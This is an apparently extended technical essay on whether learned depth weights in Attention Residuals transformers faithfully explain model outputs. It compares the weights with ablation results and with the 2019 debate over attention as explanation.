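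Here $W_U[X]$ is the vector that gives the logit of token $X$, $\gamma$ holds the learned constants of the final normalisation, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The terms add up to the logit as long as they all use the RMS from the original run. Replacing $W_U[X]$ with the difference between two tokens' vectors gives the margin between their logits.

With $\gamma$ set to one and $u$ as the vector for "Rome" minus "Paris", the worked example gives these results:

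| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weight times length | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| ALTI share | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Change in readout when removed, other outputs fixed | +0.41 | 0 | −0.72 |

Of the four measures, only direct logit attribution ranks C first. It is still wrong about A and B because it holds the RMS fixed, even though removal would change it.

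Its other advantage is that it can be positive or negative. *Semantic Gravity Wells* used it to study why telling a model not to say a word often fails. In the last layers, the attention sublayers pushed against the forbidden word while the MLPs pushed towards it. Attention to the instruction barely differed between successes and failures, so anyone who looked only at the weights would have missed most of what separated them. This result concerns attention over tokens, but depth weights are also never negative, so they wouldn't show that a layer opposes the answer either.

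Such opposition is very common, at least among small components. Oskin added up the positive and negative contributions to the predicted token's logit in eighteen models. In the median model, the contributions against the token came to seven times the net total. In the 12-layer model, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution, but it took 23,971 to account for 90% of the total when signs were ignored. A neuron is far smaller than a layer, and much of this opposition may cancel within a single layer's output. But the comparison shows how much treating every contribution as positive can change an account.

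A logit also omits part of what makes an answer likely. A layer that lowers the logit of "Paris" makes "Rome" more probable without changing the logit of "Rome". Measuring the margin catches this for one chosen rival. Working backwards from the probabilities would catch it for all rivals, but this is difficult because, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains, the gradient of the softmax vanishes when the model is very confident. Its method therefore starts from the logit, and the paper acknowledges that this makes it miss components whose role is suppression.

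### Why late layers get too much credit

Direct logit attribution credits the component that wrote to the output, even if that component only passed on information from an earlier one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the model must label a new item after seeing labeled examples. Some heads gather the labels from the examples, and other heads in the final six layers, which the paper calls copiers, turn this information into logits. By direct attribution, attention in those six layers contributed +0.66, while attention in the nine layers before them contributed +0.14. The paper says that this accounting credits "the last component that wrote" and uses a separate analysis to trace the information to its source.

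Oskin tried to measure the bias in the 12-layer model. The later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the later half's 16 most-credited components changed 32% of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29%. Late components seem to receive more credit because their outputs line up more directly with the logits, whereas the outputs of early components are mostly used by other layers.

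Oskin states that the attribution over-credits late layers "by a factor of 0.53" when 16 components are removed and 0.65 when 64 are. A factor below one is a confusing way to express an excess, and the passage gives no formula for it. The figures fit a ratio of ratios:

$$\frac{\text{late effect} / \text{early effect}}{\text{late credit} / \text{early credit}} \approx \frac{32/29}{2} \approx 0.55.$$

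On this reading, a value of 1 would mean that credit matched effect. A value of 0.53 means that late layers got about 1.9 times (1/0.53) as much credit, relative to early layers, as their effect justified. With 64 components, they got about 1.5 times as much.

The true bias may well be larger, because Oskin chose which components to remove by their direct credit and so would never have removed an early component that acts entirely through later layers. The comparison is also between an amount of logit and a share of changed predictions, which need not grow in proportion. There is no reason to use either factor as a constant to correct other models, and Oskin notes that the same measurement on models trained by other people does not always show over-crediting.

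These models had ordinary residual streams, so the figures do not carry over to Attention Residuals. The mechanism should carry over, since a late layer in either design can pass on what an early layer computed. Multiplying the final depth weights by each source's direct contribution to the logit would correct the errors of length and direction, but it would still credit the last layer to write a result, even if an earlier layer computed it.

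### Tracing credit back through the layers

A method that credits early layers for what later layers do with their outputs has to divide each later layer's output among the sources in its input. ALTI-Logit does this for tokens. It calculates how much each attention sublayer adds to a logit through each position, then uses ALTI shares to trace those amounts back to the input. It can leave out the mixing inside MLPs because an MLP doesn't move information between positions. A method that divides credit by depth has to account for that mixing, because an MLP nonlinearly combines everything in its input mix, including the outputs of many layers.

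*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes the MLPs. It splits the vector at each position into parts, for example one per attention head, and sends the parts through the remaining layers side by side. It keeps the attention weights and the neurons' activations at their values from the original run, so that attention and normalisation act on each part separately. It divides each neuron's output among the parts using a softmax over how strongly each part lines up with the neuron's input vector. At the end, the parts add up exactly to the original logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* instead replaces the attention softmax with a linear approximation, and loses about 2.3% of the credit in each layer.

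Hong and colleagues tested DePass's scores by removing components from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The tasks were recalling facts and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Accuracy fell more when they removed the attention heads and neurons that DePass ranked highest than when they removed those ranked highest by output length, activation size or a gradient-based approximation. This result supports judging a component by more than the length of its output.

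They also used DePass to find misleading words in prompts. False information cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions from 61% to 3%. Masking the words DePass identified raised accuracy to 59%, compared with 16% for an earlier masking method. But the earlier method did better for both smaller Qwen2 models on a second set of questions.

DePass could probably be extended to models with depth weights, since the mix is another weighted sum once the weights are fixed. But fixing them leaves out some of the effects in the worked example. DePass would divide up the (−3, 9) that C's layer wrote. It would not calculate the (9, 0) that the layer would have written without A, or the weight that C would then have received. An attribution can therefore account for every part of a logit and still wrongly predict the effect of removing a layer.

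The way DePass divides a neuron's output among sources is also partly a matter of convention. Suppose a neuron reads the example's mix along $u$. The weighted outputs of A, B and C score 0, 0.3 and 0.9, which the softmax turns into shares of 21%, 28% and 51%. A gets a fifth of the neuron's output although it added nothing to the input along $u$. The shares also depend on scale, because the formula in the paper applies the softmax to the parts before normalisation. If all three sources were ten times as long, RMSNorm would cancel the difference and the neuron's output would not change, but C's share would rise from 51% to 99.7%.

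## Do depth weights agree with ablation?

Depth weights agree only partly with ablation, and the direct evidence comes from a single study. Javadov masked groups of sources in one small model with Block AttnRes and compared the damage with the depth weights. The weights identified the right half of the routes through the model, but their ranking within that half was exactly reversed. A later study tested similar weights over the previous token's layers and found that they roughly agreed with interventions, although the test's design made some agreement likely. Both studies used softmax weights, so neither is direct evidence about sparse ones.

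### Javadov's task and masks

Javadov's 200 prompts are small lookup tasks. Each one pairs two to four names with values, such as a colour, a shape or a number, then asks for the value paired with one of the names. The model scores four candidate answers by log-probability, and the wrong candidates come from the same prompt where possible. The trained model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, chose correctly 54% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%, and guessing only among candidates that appear in the prompt would score about 36%, so the model had learned to match names with values, but not reliably.

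Javadov sorts the sources at each read into four families:

- the embedding
- the current source, which is the block still in progress
- the previous block, which is the most recently completed one
- the older blocks, which are all the completed blocks before that

To ablate a family, Javadov sets its weights to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one again:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_s = \frac{m_s\,\alpha_s}{\sum_{s'} m_{s'}\,\alpha_{s'}},$$

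where $m_s$ is 0 for the masked sources and 1 for the rest. If the embedding, the current source and the older blocks have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, masking the embedding changes the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. The model then recomputes everything that follows. Javadov could apply the mask only to reads before attention sublayers or only to reads before MLPs, and only to the early, middle or late third of the layers.

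This procedure removes only the direct route from a source to the sites where it is masked. The source still exists, and later sources may contain information that another sublayer took from it. A small effect therefore means that the model could do without reading the source directly at those sites, not that it could do without the layer that produced it.

### A control whose weights never change

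Javadov ran the same tests on an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with plain residuals. The code that runs Block AttnRes can load such a model by setting every query to zero and adding a constant $\beta = 3$ to the current source's score. With $S$ sources, the current one then gets a weight of

$$\alpha_{\text{current}} = \frac{e^{3}}{S - 1 + e^{3}},$$

and the others share the rest equally. The current source's weight is 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight. Averaged over the model's layers the formula gives 0.840, and Javadov measured 0.840. The weights are the same for every prompt.

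Masking the current source cut the control's accuracy from 56% to 31% and lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 8.24. Masking any other family changed the log-probability by at most 0.02. The source with the highest weight therefore also had the largest effect when masked, so these weights would pass a simple ablation test of faithfulness. But they are as constant across inputs as DenseFormer's, which shows that weights can agree with ablation without explaining a particular answer.

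Javadov concludes that weights obtained by wrapping an ordinary model are uninformative by construction. That is right, but it follows from the formula without an experiment. The control is more useful for showing that equal weights can have unequal effects. The current source had a weight of 0.840 before both attention and MLPs, but masking it lowered log-probability by 2.64 before attention and by 8.82 before MLPs, more than three times as much.

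### Weights and effects in the trained model

The other model learned its depth weights during training. Combining Javadov's figures for weights and for ablations gives eight routes, listed here by weight:

| Source | Read before | Average weight | Fall in log-probability when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | MLP | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Older blocks | Attention | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Current | Attention | 0.338 | 2.44 |
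| Embedding | MLP | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Embedding | Attention | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Previous block | Attention | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| Previous block | MLP | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | MLP | 0.083 | −0.19 |

A fall of 6.38 divides the probability of the right answer by about 590, and a fall of 1.25 divides it by 3.5. The embedding's weight before MLPs was well under half the current source's, but masking the embedding did far more damage.

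Javadov concludes that average weight and causal importance "dissociate sharply", and describes three kinds of mismatch. Older blocks have large weights but small effects before attention, as does the current source before MLPs. The embedding has a small weight but a large effect before MLPs. The previous block has a noticeable weight but no detectable effect.

The figures support a milder conclusion. The four highest weights and the four largest effects belong to the same four routes. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen one time in 70. That figure is only a rough guide, because the weights before each kind of sublayer must sum to one and all eight come from one model. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.74, calculated here from the published figures; Javadov does not report one. Both before attention and before MLPs, the weights rank the four families in the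 order of their effects, except that the top two are swapped. The older blocks before attention also have a substantial effect, the third largest of the eight, which divides the probability of the right answer by 6.6.

The weights are much worse at showing how large an effect is. The linear correlation between the columns is only 0.27. The embedding's two weights, 0.228 and 0.195, are nearly equal, but the effect for one is 49 times the effect for the other.

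An auditor who ablated only the two routes with the highest weights would miss the most important one. Ablating the top four would find every large effect with half the interventions, but the auditor couldn't tell from the weights to stop there. The weight drops by only 0.033 from the fourth route to the fifth, while the effect drops from 6.38 to 0.13.

The claim about the previous block also needs qualifying. Masking it in every read lowered the average log-probability by only 0.08, and accuracy rose slightly, from 54% to 54.5%. But the mask changed the model's choice on 18 of the 200 prompts (9%), compared with one prompt in the control. The trained model evidently did use this route, and the changes for better and worse mostly cancelled in the average.

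Javadov also tried keeping one family and masking all the others. In the control, the current source alone gave 55.5% accuracy, nearly the full score. In the trained model, the current source alone gave 24% and the embedding alone gave 21.5%, both about chance. The trained model needed several depths together, so for these prompts the answer can't be attributed to any one family.

### What the averages leave out

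The comparison between weights and effects is less direct than the table suggests, because the two columns average over different things. One difference concerns depth. Javadov measured the effects separately for each third of the model and found that most of them were concentrated in a few places:

| Source | Read before | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | MLP | 6.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
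| Current | Attention | 2.32 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Current | MLP | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Older blocks | Attention | 0.08 | −0.08 | 1.73 |

The published weights are averages over all 28 layers, but the embedding's whole effect before MLPs comes from the first nine. If all its weight were in those nine layers too, its average weight there would be 0.71, compared with 0.228 over all 28. Javadov gives no weights by depth, so the true figure for the first nine could be anything up to 0.71. Weights for individual layers might therefore agree with ablation much better than the averages do.

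The average weight on older blocks has a similar problem. No older blocks exist until the ninth layer, so their average of 0.368 before attention corresponds to about 0.52 in the layers that could read them.

The early layers also have fewer sources to read from. In the first four, the only sources are the embedding and the current block, so masking one leaves a sublayer with only the other, regardless of the weights. This drastically changes the input of every early MLP. A late read still has up to seven sources after losing one, which may partly explain why the largest effects are early.

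Javadov also averaged the weights at the last token only, and only over prompts that the model answered correctly. The ablation effects cover all 200 prompts, and the masks apparently apply to every token, since Javadov describes no way of restricting them to one. If the early MLPs need the embedding mainly to process the names and values in the list, masking it would ruin the answer, but the weights at the last token wouldn't show that need.

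Finally, the log-probability of the right answer falls both when a model loses the particular fact it needs and when it stops working. Masking the embedding in every read reduced accuracy to 23.5%, which is what a broken model would score. This result shows that the model depends on the route from the embedding to the early MLPs, but not that the route carries the answer. Testing that would require patching in the embeddings from a prompt with different values and checking whether the answer changed to match.

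Javadov acknowledges that the task is artificial, that the study covers only one trained model, and that other routes may substitute for a route whose ablation has no measurable effect. How far such substitution can distort ablation is a problem for all these tests. The model was also lightly trained. Luo and Cai (2025), who describe the code behind Javadov's models in *Open Attention Residuals*, report training models of this size for 20,000 steps. (The 2025 date is probably wrong, because the design they reproduce appeared in March 2026.) They also tried adding depth weights to models after ordinary training. Those models put most of their weight on the most recent layer, and when the bonus for the current source was learnable, training increased it. Javadov's results may therefore not hold for models converted this way, which Javadov lists as a condition still to test.

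### When sources contain each other

The previous block may have seemed to matter so little because of how the code defines its sources. In Chen and colleagues' published design, each completed block is a separate sum. Javadov's equation for the design instead mixes running states, each of which includes everything below it. If the tested model worked that way, its current source would already have contained the previous block's output, so masking that block would have removed very little.

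Other evidence also suggests that the sources overlap. Luo and Cai write that the sources in their version without blocks differ "by only one small residual update", which is true of running totals but not of separate outputs. The control is also evidence of overlap, because an ordinary transformer takes the complete running total as its input. On three short prompts, wrapping the control changed its logits by only 0.21 on average. The change would probably have been larger if the control's main source had held only the latest block.

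However, *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) includes pseudocode for Block AttnRes that restarts the sum at each block boundary, which would keep the blocks separate, while its text describes the sources as running sums. Anyone repeating Javadov's study should first settle which description is correct, because that determines what masking a source removes.

Overlap between sources can affect the weights as well as the ablations. Luo and colleagues trained a 28-layer model whose sources were running totals and found that the largest weight at a read fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers. Neighbouring totals are nearly the same vector, so they get nearly the same score. When each source held only the change since the last one, the largest weight stayed at around 0.6. Weights can therefore be flat because the sources are near-copies, even if the model doesn't need information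 from every depth. Masking one of several near-copies will also do little damage, so weights and ablation could both underestimate how much the model relies on what the copies share.

Luo and colleagues conclude from the flat weights that the model has lost its ability to select among earlier layers, but they do not ablate any sources to check. Javadov's result for late attention suggests caution, since masking the older blocks there lowered log-probability by 1.73 even though they shared their weight among as many as five sources.

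The sharper weights in *Delta Attention Residuals* also mean something different. That design adds the weighted mix to the ordinary residual stream instead of replacing it:

$$h = \tilde{h} + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the running total. Since $\tilde{h}$ already contains every earlier output at full strength, a source with a weight of 0.6 enters the sum with a factor of 1.6, and a source with a weight of zero still enters with a factor of 1. Masking a weight would test only the extra amount. In a design like this, even an exact zero would not show that a later layer had ignored the source.

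### Weights over the previous token's layers

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested depth weights in a design called Attention Latent Feedback. A language model finishes all its layers for one token before it starts on the next, but the early layers working on the new token normally cannot read what the late layers computed for the old one. Attention Latent Feedback lets each sublayer read the previous token's outputs from its own depth upwards. Sublayer $l$ receives

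$$h_l = (1 - \rho_l)\,x_l + \rho_l\,c_l \sum_{i \ge l} \beta_{l,i}\,M_i\,v_i^{\text{prev}}.$$

Here $x_l$ is the sublayer's ordinary input, $v_i^{\text{prev}}$ is the output of sublayer $i$ for the previous token, and $M_i$ is a learned matrix that adapts this output for use as feedback. The depth weights $\beta_{l,i}$ come from a softmax with a learned query, as in Attention Residuals. The factor $c_l$ scales the feedback to the size of the ordinary input, and the learned share $\rho_l$ sets how much of the feedback to mix in.

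The share $\rho_l$ makes the depth weights harder to interpret. If $\rho_l$ is 0.05, a depth weight of 0.6 gives a source only 3% of the mix. Training starts every share at 0.01 and adjusts it. In the largest model, the lower half of the sublayers ended up with 73% of the total share, so Xiong and colleagues multiply the weights by the shares when they summarise which depths the model uses.

The three trained models had 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 billion parameters and 8, 10 and 12 layers. In all three, most of the weight fell on outputs close to the depth of the sublayer reading them. After adjusting for the shares, the four nearest outputs received 73%, 68% and 64% of the weight, compared with 46%, 38% and 32% if every available output had counted equally. In the largest model, the average source was 55% of the way up the stack. Equal weights would have put it at 70%, since every sublayer can read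 the top outputs but only the lowest sublayers can read the low ones. The model therefore gave more weight to intermediate layers than to the top ones.

To test this, Xiong and colleagues kept the feedback from one layer and removed the rest. They scored layer $b$ by how much of the feedback's benefit survived:

$$\text{score}(b) = 1 - \frac{L_b - L_{\text{all}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{all}}}.$$

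Here $L_{\text{all}}$ is the loss with all the feedback, $L_{\text{none}}$ the loss without any, and $L_b$ the loss when only layer $b$ supplies it. The most useful middle layer alone kept 40% of the benefit, while all the layers in the top quarter together kept 21%. Intermediate layers received more weight and were also more useful in the interventions.

This is weaker support for the weights than it appears, because the test kept each layer's learned weight. Suppose two layers supplied identical vectors, one with a weight of 0.4 and the other with 0.05. The first would deliver eight times as much feedback when tested alone and would probably score much higher. The intervention measures each layer's weighted contribution to the mix, which is what Xiong and colleagues wanted to know, but it cannot identify a low-weight layer whose content would have been just as useful. The 40% is also the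 result for the best layer, which one can only pick after testing them all.

Their retrained models avoid this problem because each could adapt during training to the sources it had. Restricting feedback to the last layer's outputs raised the smallest model's loss by 0.0051. The complete design had lowered it by 0.0244, so outputs from lower layers clearly helped.

Another experiment suggests that "intermediate" covers a wide range of depths. Xiong and colleagues added the state after one layer to the next token's embedding and varied which layer they used. The best choice was layer 7 of 8 in one model and layer 8 of 10 in another, although a later passage gives layer 6 for the smaller model. Layer 7 of 8 is in the top quarter, which did poorly in the single-layer test. The two tests need not agree, because they feed information into different places, but they do not identify one depth as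 the source of the benefit.

All these results concern information from the previous token. Xiong and colleagues also added feedback to models with Attention Residuals, but they mapped and tested the feedback weights, not the weights a sublayer uses to mix earlier outputs for the current token. The scores are also averages over held-out text, so they don't show whether the weights explain any particular prediction.

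### Replacing learned weights with fixed ones

If the exact weights matter, fixing them should make a model worse. Xiong and colleagues trained a version in which every sublayer averages the four nearest outputs, with each weight fixed at 0.25. This version kept 94% of the loss reduction in the smallest model and 89% in the largest. On seventeen tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics, the largest model scored 46.75% with fixed weights and 46.98% with learned ones.

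The fixed weights don't show which of the four outputs a given prediction needed, yet the model performs almost as well. Much of the token-to-token variation in the learned weights therefore seems to have little effect on average performance. However, this comparison is between separately trained models. The fixed version learned its other parameters to suit equal weights, and overwriting the weights of a finished model could do more harm.

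The percentages also overstate how well the fixed window does. Both versions add the previous token's final state to the next embedding, and in the smallest model this alone reduced the loss by 0.0189. The depth reads brought the total reduction to 0.0244 with learned weights and 0.0231 with fixed ones, so the fixed window kept about 76% of what the depth reads added with learned weights.

Its disadvantage grew with model size, from 0.0013 to 0.0018 to 0.0024. Each difference is below the 0.003 that Xiong and colleagues require before acting on a single comparison, but the steady increase suggests a real effect. Four sublayers make up a quarter of an 8-layer model and a sixth of a 12-layer one. In a 93-layer model such as Kimi K3, a window of four would leave out almost all the sublayers, and learned weights might matter much more.

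A different experiment found that learned weights did matter. In an attention sublayer, query and key vectors determine which tokens to attend to, and value vectors hold the content copied from those tokens. Block AttnRes computes all three from the same mix of depths. *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals* (Wang, 2026) gave the values their own depth weights. This lowered the loss in all ten paired training runs, by an average of 0.030 in a model with 120 million parameters and 0.025 in one with 343 million.

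Wang then fixed the new value weights so that every source counted equally, in shorter runs with one random seed. Almost all the benefit disappeared:

| Parameters | Block AttnRes | Separate learned weights for values | Equal weights for values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 3.5416 | 3.4994 | 3.5393 |
| 343 million | 3.4175 | 3.3787 | 3.4175 |

The two results can both be right. Wang's equal weights covered every available source, whereas Xiong and colleagues averaged only the four outputs that their learned maps had marked as important. Which group of sources a sublayer reads may matter much more than how it divides the weight within that group. Javadov's table similarly has the right group of routes in the wrong order. But these are very different experiments, and the fixed-weight comparisons measure how well models predict text, not whether their weights are faithful.

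Wang also found that the learned weights for values differed substantially from those for queries and keys. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, was about 0.22, where the maximum is 0.69. An ordinary Block AttnRes model has to use one set of weights before attention for all three. The late attention sublayers that Javadov found to need older blocks might therefore have needed them to find the right token (queries and keys), to copy its content (values), or both. Neither the weights nor the ablation can distinguish these possibilities.

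### The tests that are missing

No other published study appears to compare depth weights with ablation, but new designs keep producing weights that one could test by ablation. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), for example, gives each read several sets of weights, called streams. Its averaged maps come from a model with 10 billion parameters and four streams. Before MLPs, two streams gave the embedding a prominent weight and the other two gave it relatively little. Two streams repeatedly favoured block 6, and another favoured block 7.

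*Dual Attention Residuals* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions, but they test the roles of two parallel residual streams, not whether depth weights agree with ablation. The design would be an interesting test case for depth weights because it computes the weights from one stream and applies them to the vectors in the other. A source can then get a high weight even if nothing in the vector the model reads matches the query.

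There also seems to be no published causal test of the depth weights in Kimi K3, or of truly sparse depth weights in any model. The fixed window of Xiong and colleagues comes closest to a test of sparse weights, since every output outside the window has a weight of exactly zero. But the designers chose those zeros and applied them to every input, so they cannot show whether a model that learns to set weights to zero does so for the layers it doesn't need.

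The most important missing test is whether weights explain individual outputs. Javadov's correlation of 0.74 compares averages over many prompts, and constant weights could have produced the same number. To run the test, one would mask each source separately on each prompt and check whether a source that gets more weight than usual also has a larger effect than usual. This would take fairly little compute in K3. Its reads have at most nine sources, so masking each one wherever it occurs would take nine runs per prompt, or 1,800 runs for 200 prompts. Those runs would test blocks rather than single layers.

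## What did the dispute over attention as explanation establish?

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights over the words of a text explain a model's prediction. They established that the weights are a noisy guide to what a model relies on. The weights were least reliable when the vectors being weighted contained information from one another. Layer outputs always contain information from other layers, because each layer computes its output from earlier ones.

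Many of the models in the dispute were text classifiers built on an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and updates a running state. A BiLSTM combines two LSTMs, one running forwards and one backwards, so the vector for each word can hold information from the whole text. An attention layer takes a softmax-weighted sum of these vectors, much as a read in Attention Residuals does with earlier outputs, and a final layer uses the sum to classify the text.

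### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019) began the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both ideas on seven text classification datasets, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

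"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the prediction when the experimenter deletes the word and reruns the model. The gradient is the sensitivity of the prediction to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The paper compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the BiLSTM, the average tau between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and the average tau between attention weights and leave-one-out importance ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

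Jain and Wallace acknowledged that long texts could lower tau because they contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise. But they also trained models that process each word separately before the attention layer, and on the same texts the average tau with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Noise from irrelevant words should have affected both kinds of model, so it can't fully explain the lower tau. They suspected that the BiLSTM lowered it by mixing words together before the attention layer weights them.

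This test works equally well for depth. Across the eight routes in Javadov's model, the tau between weight and effect is 0.50, calculated here from the published figures. That is slightly above the BiLSTM range, but the comparison favors the depth weights because Javadov's figures are averages over many prompts, whereas Jain and Wallace computed tau separately for each text.

In their other test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. In one example, a reviewer complains that a film was a waste of time, and the model gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. The original weights emphasised "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

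For each text, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, very different weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record made the diagnosis clear.

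### Removing the items with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked more narrowly whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. This is closer to the question about depth, where the vectors of interest are the layers' outputs. They set some weights to zero and rescaled the rest, as Javadov later did for depth.

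Many of their models had two attention layers, one over the words in each sentence and one over the sentences, and they tested the second. Their documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences, so that layer had about as many sources as a read in Block AttnRes.

They first removed the sentence with the highest weight and compared the effect with that of removing another sentence at random. Removing the top sentence usually had the larger effect, and when it did not, the two weights tended to be close. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In only 8% to 12%, the class changed when the top sentence was removed but not when the random one was. Even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

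Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance well, few removals should be enough. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight. In all 16 models that mixed words or sentences before the final attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

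The worked example of sources A, B and C suggests why. The final layer of these models is linear, so the gradient for item $i$ is proportional to $u \cdot h_i$, where $h_i$ is the item's vector and $u$ is the winning class's vector minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' vectors. Multiplying this by the item's weight $\alpha_i$ gives $\alpha_i (u \cdot h_i)$, the item's contribution to the readout. Ranking items by gradient ignores the size of the weights, yet it did far better than ranking them by weight. In these models, the direction and length of an item's vector therefore indicated the item's importance better than its weight did.

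In models that did not mix words before the attention layer, the attention weights did about as well as the gradients or better, and removing far fewer vectors was enough to change a decision. Serrano and Smith concluded that the bidirectional GRU in some of their models, a close relative of the BiLSTM, spreads the evidence for a class over many vectors. Removing a few of them then has little effect on the decision, whatever their weights.

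Anyone repeating this experiment on a language model would need a different measure of success. Serrano and Smith warn that when a model chooses among many possible outputs, almost any change might alter its top choice, so a change in log-probability would be more informative. They also could not find the smallest set of items whose removal changes a decision, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of items. That search is feasible over depth. A read in Kimi K3 has at most nine sources, so there are at most 510 ways to remove some but not all of them. An auditor could try every one at a given read and check whether the weights pick out the smallest set that matters.

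### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not the conclusions they drew from the alternative weights. No model had produced those weights. Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text, overwriting the output of an attention component that was trained together with the rest of the model. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave that number.

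Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation without being the only one. This is a fair point about plausible explanations, or about a text with several sufficient reasons for the same verdict. But it doesn't support the claim that a model called a review negative because it attended to "waste" if the model would have given the same answer without attending to that word. They themselves advise caution to anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

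Their own experiments asked first whether a task needs attention at all. They trained models whose weights were always equal and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. They also trained complete models, which they called adversaries, to imitate the original predictions with different weights. The adversary minimises

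$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $\hat{y}_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are its predictions and weights, and $\hat{y}_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are those of the original model. TVD measures the difference between the predictions and KL the divergence between the weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the weights different.

| Task | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | Divergence of adversary's weights |
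|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested |

Equal weights did almost as well as learned weights on the last two tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the two, the hockey and baseball task, had produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's paper. But attention's correlation with gradients was also low on the other four tasks, with a tau of only 0.37 to 0.47.

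For depth, an ordinary transformer provides the equal-weights comparison. Its residual stream gives every source a weight of 1, which differs from equal softmax weights only by a constant that RMSNorm divides out. Attention Residuals beat ordinary residuals in Chen and colleagues' experiments and in a 10-billion-parameter comparison in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*. Learned depth weights therefore pass this test, but passing it shows at most that the weights are useful on average.

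The adversarial models are the stronger evidence against attention. They scored about as well as the original models while giving quite different weights, which supports a weaker form of Jain and Wallace's claim. The claim has to be weaker because the divergence had limits. When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed it almost to the maximum, F1 on the diabetes task fell to about 0.64. The result may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to make the method produce different weights in question answering and sentence inference. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that developers can train attention weights to mislead a reader with little loss of accuracy.

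Neither kind of training requires the sources to be words, so both could probably work on depth weights, but no one appears to have tried. The closest evidence is Su's finding that models with nearly the same loss can spread their depth weights very differently. An auditor who receives a model from someone else would be unwise to treat its depth weights as evidence that a layer was not involved.

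Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. On the SST reviews, the weights hardly changed between models. On records of patients without diabetes, they varied widely, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records are less impressive. Variation between seeds does not prove that weights are unfaithful, since two models may really rely on different words. Comparing seeds would be harder for depth. The input words are the same for every model, but layer 12 may do different work in each one, so a researcher would first have to match layers by function.

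In their last experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and used them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The adversary's weights gave only 0.503, and they also did badly on both sets of film reviews, though not on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention weights capture something real about which words matter.

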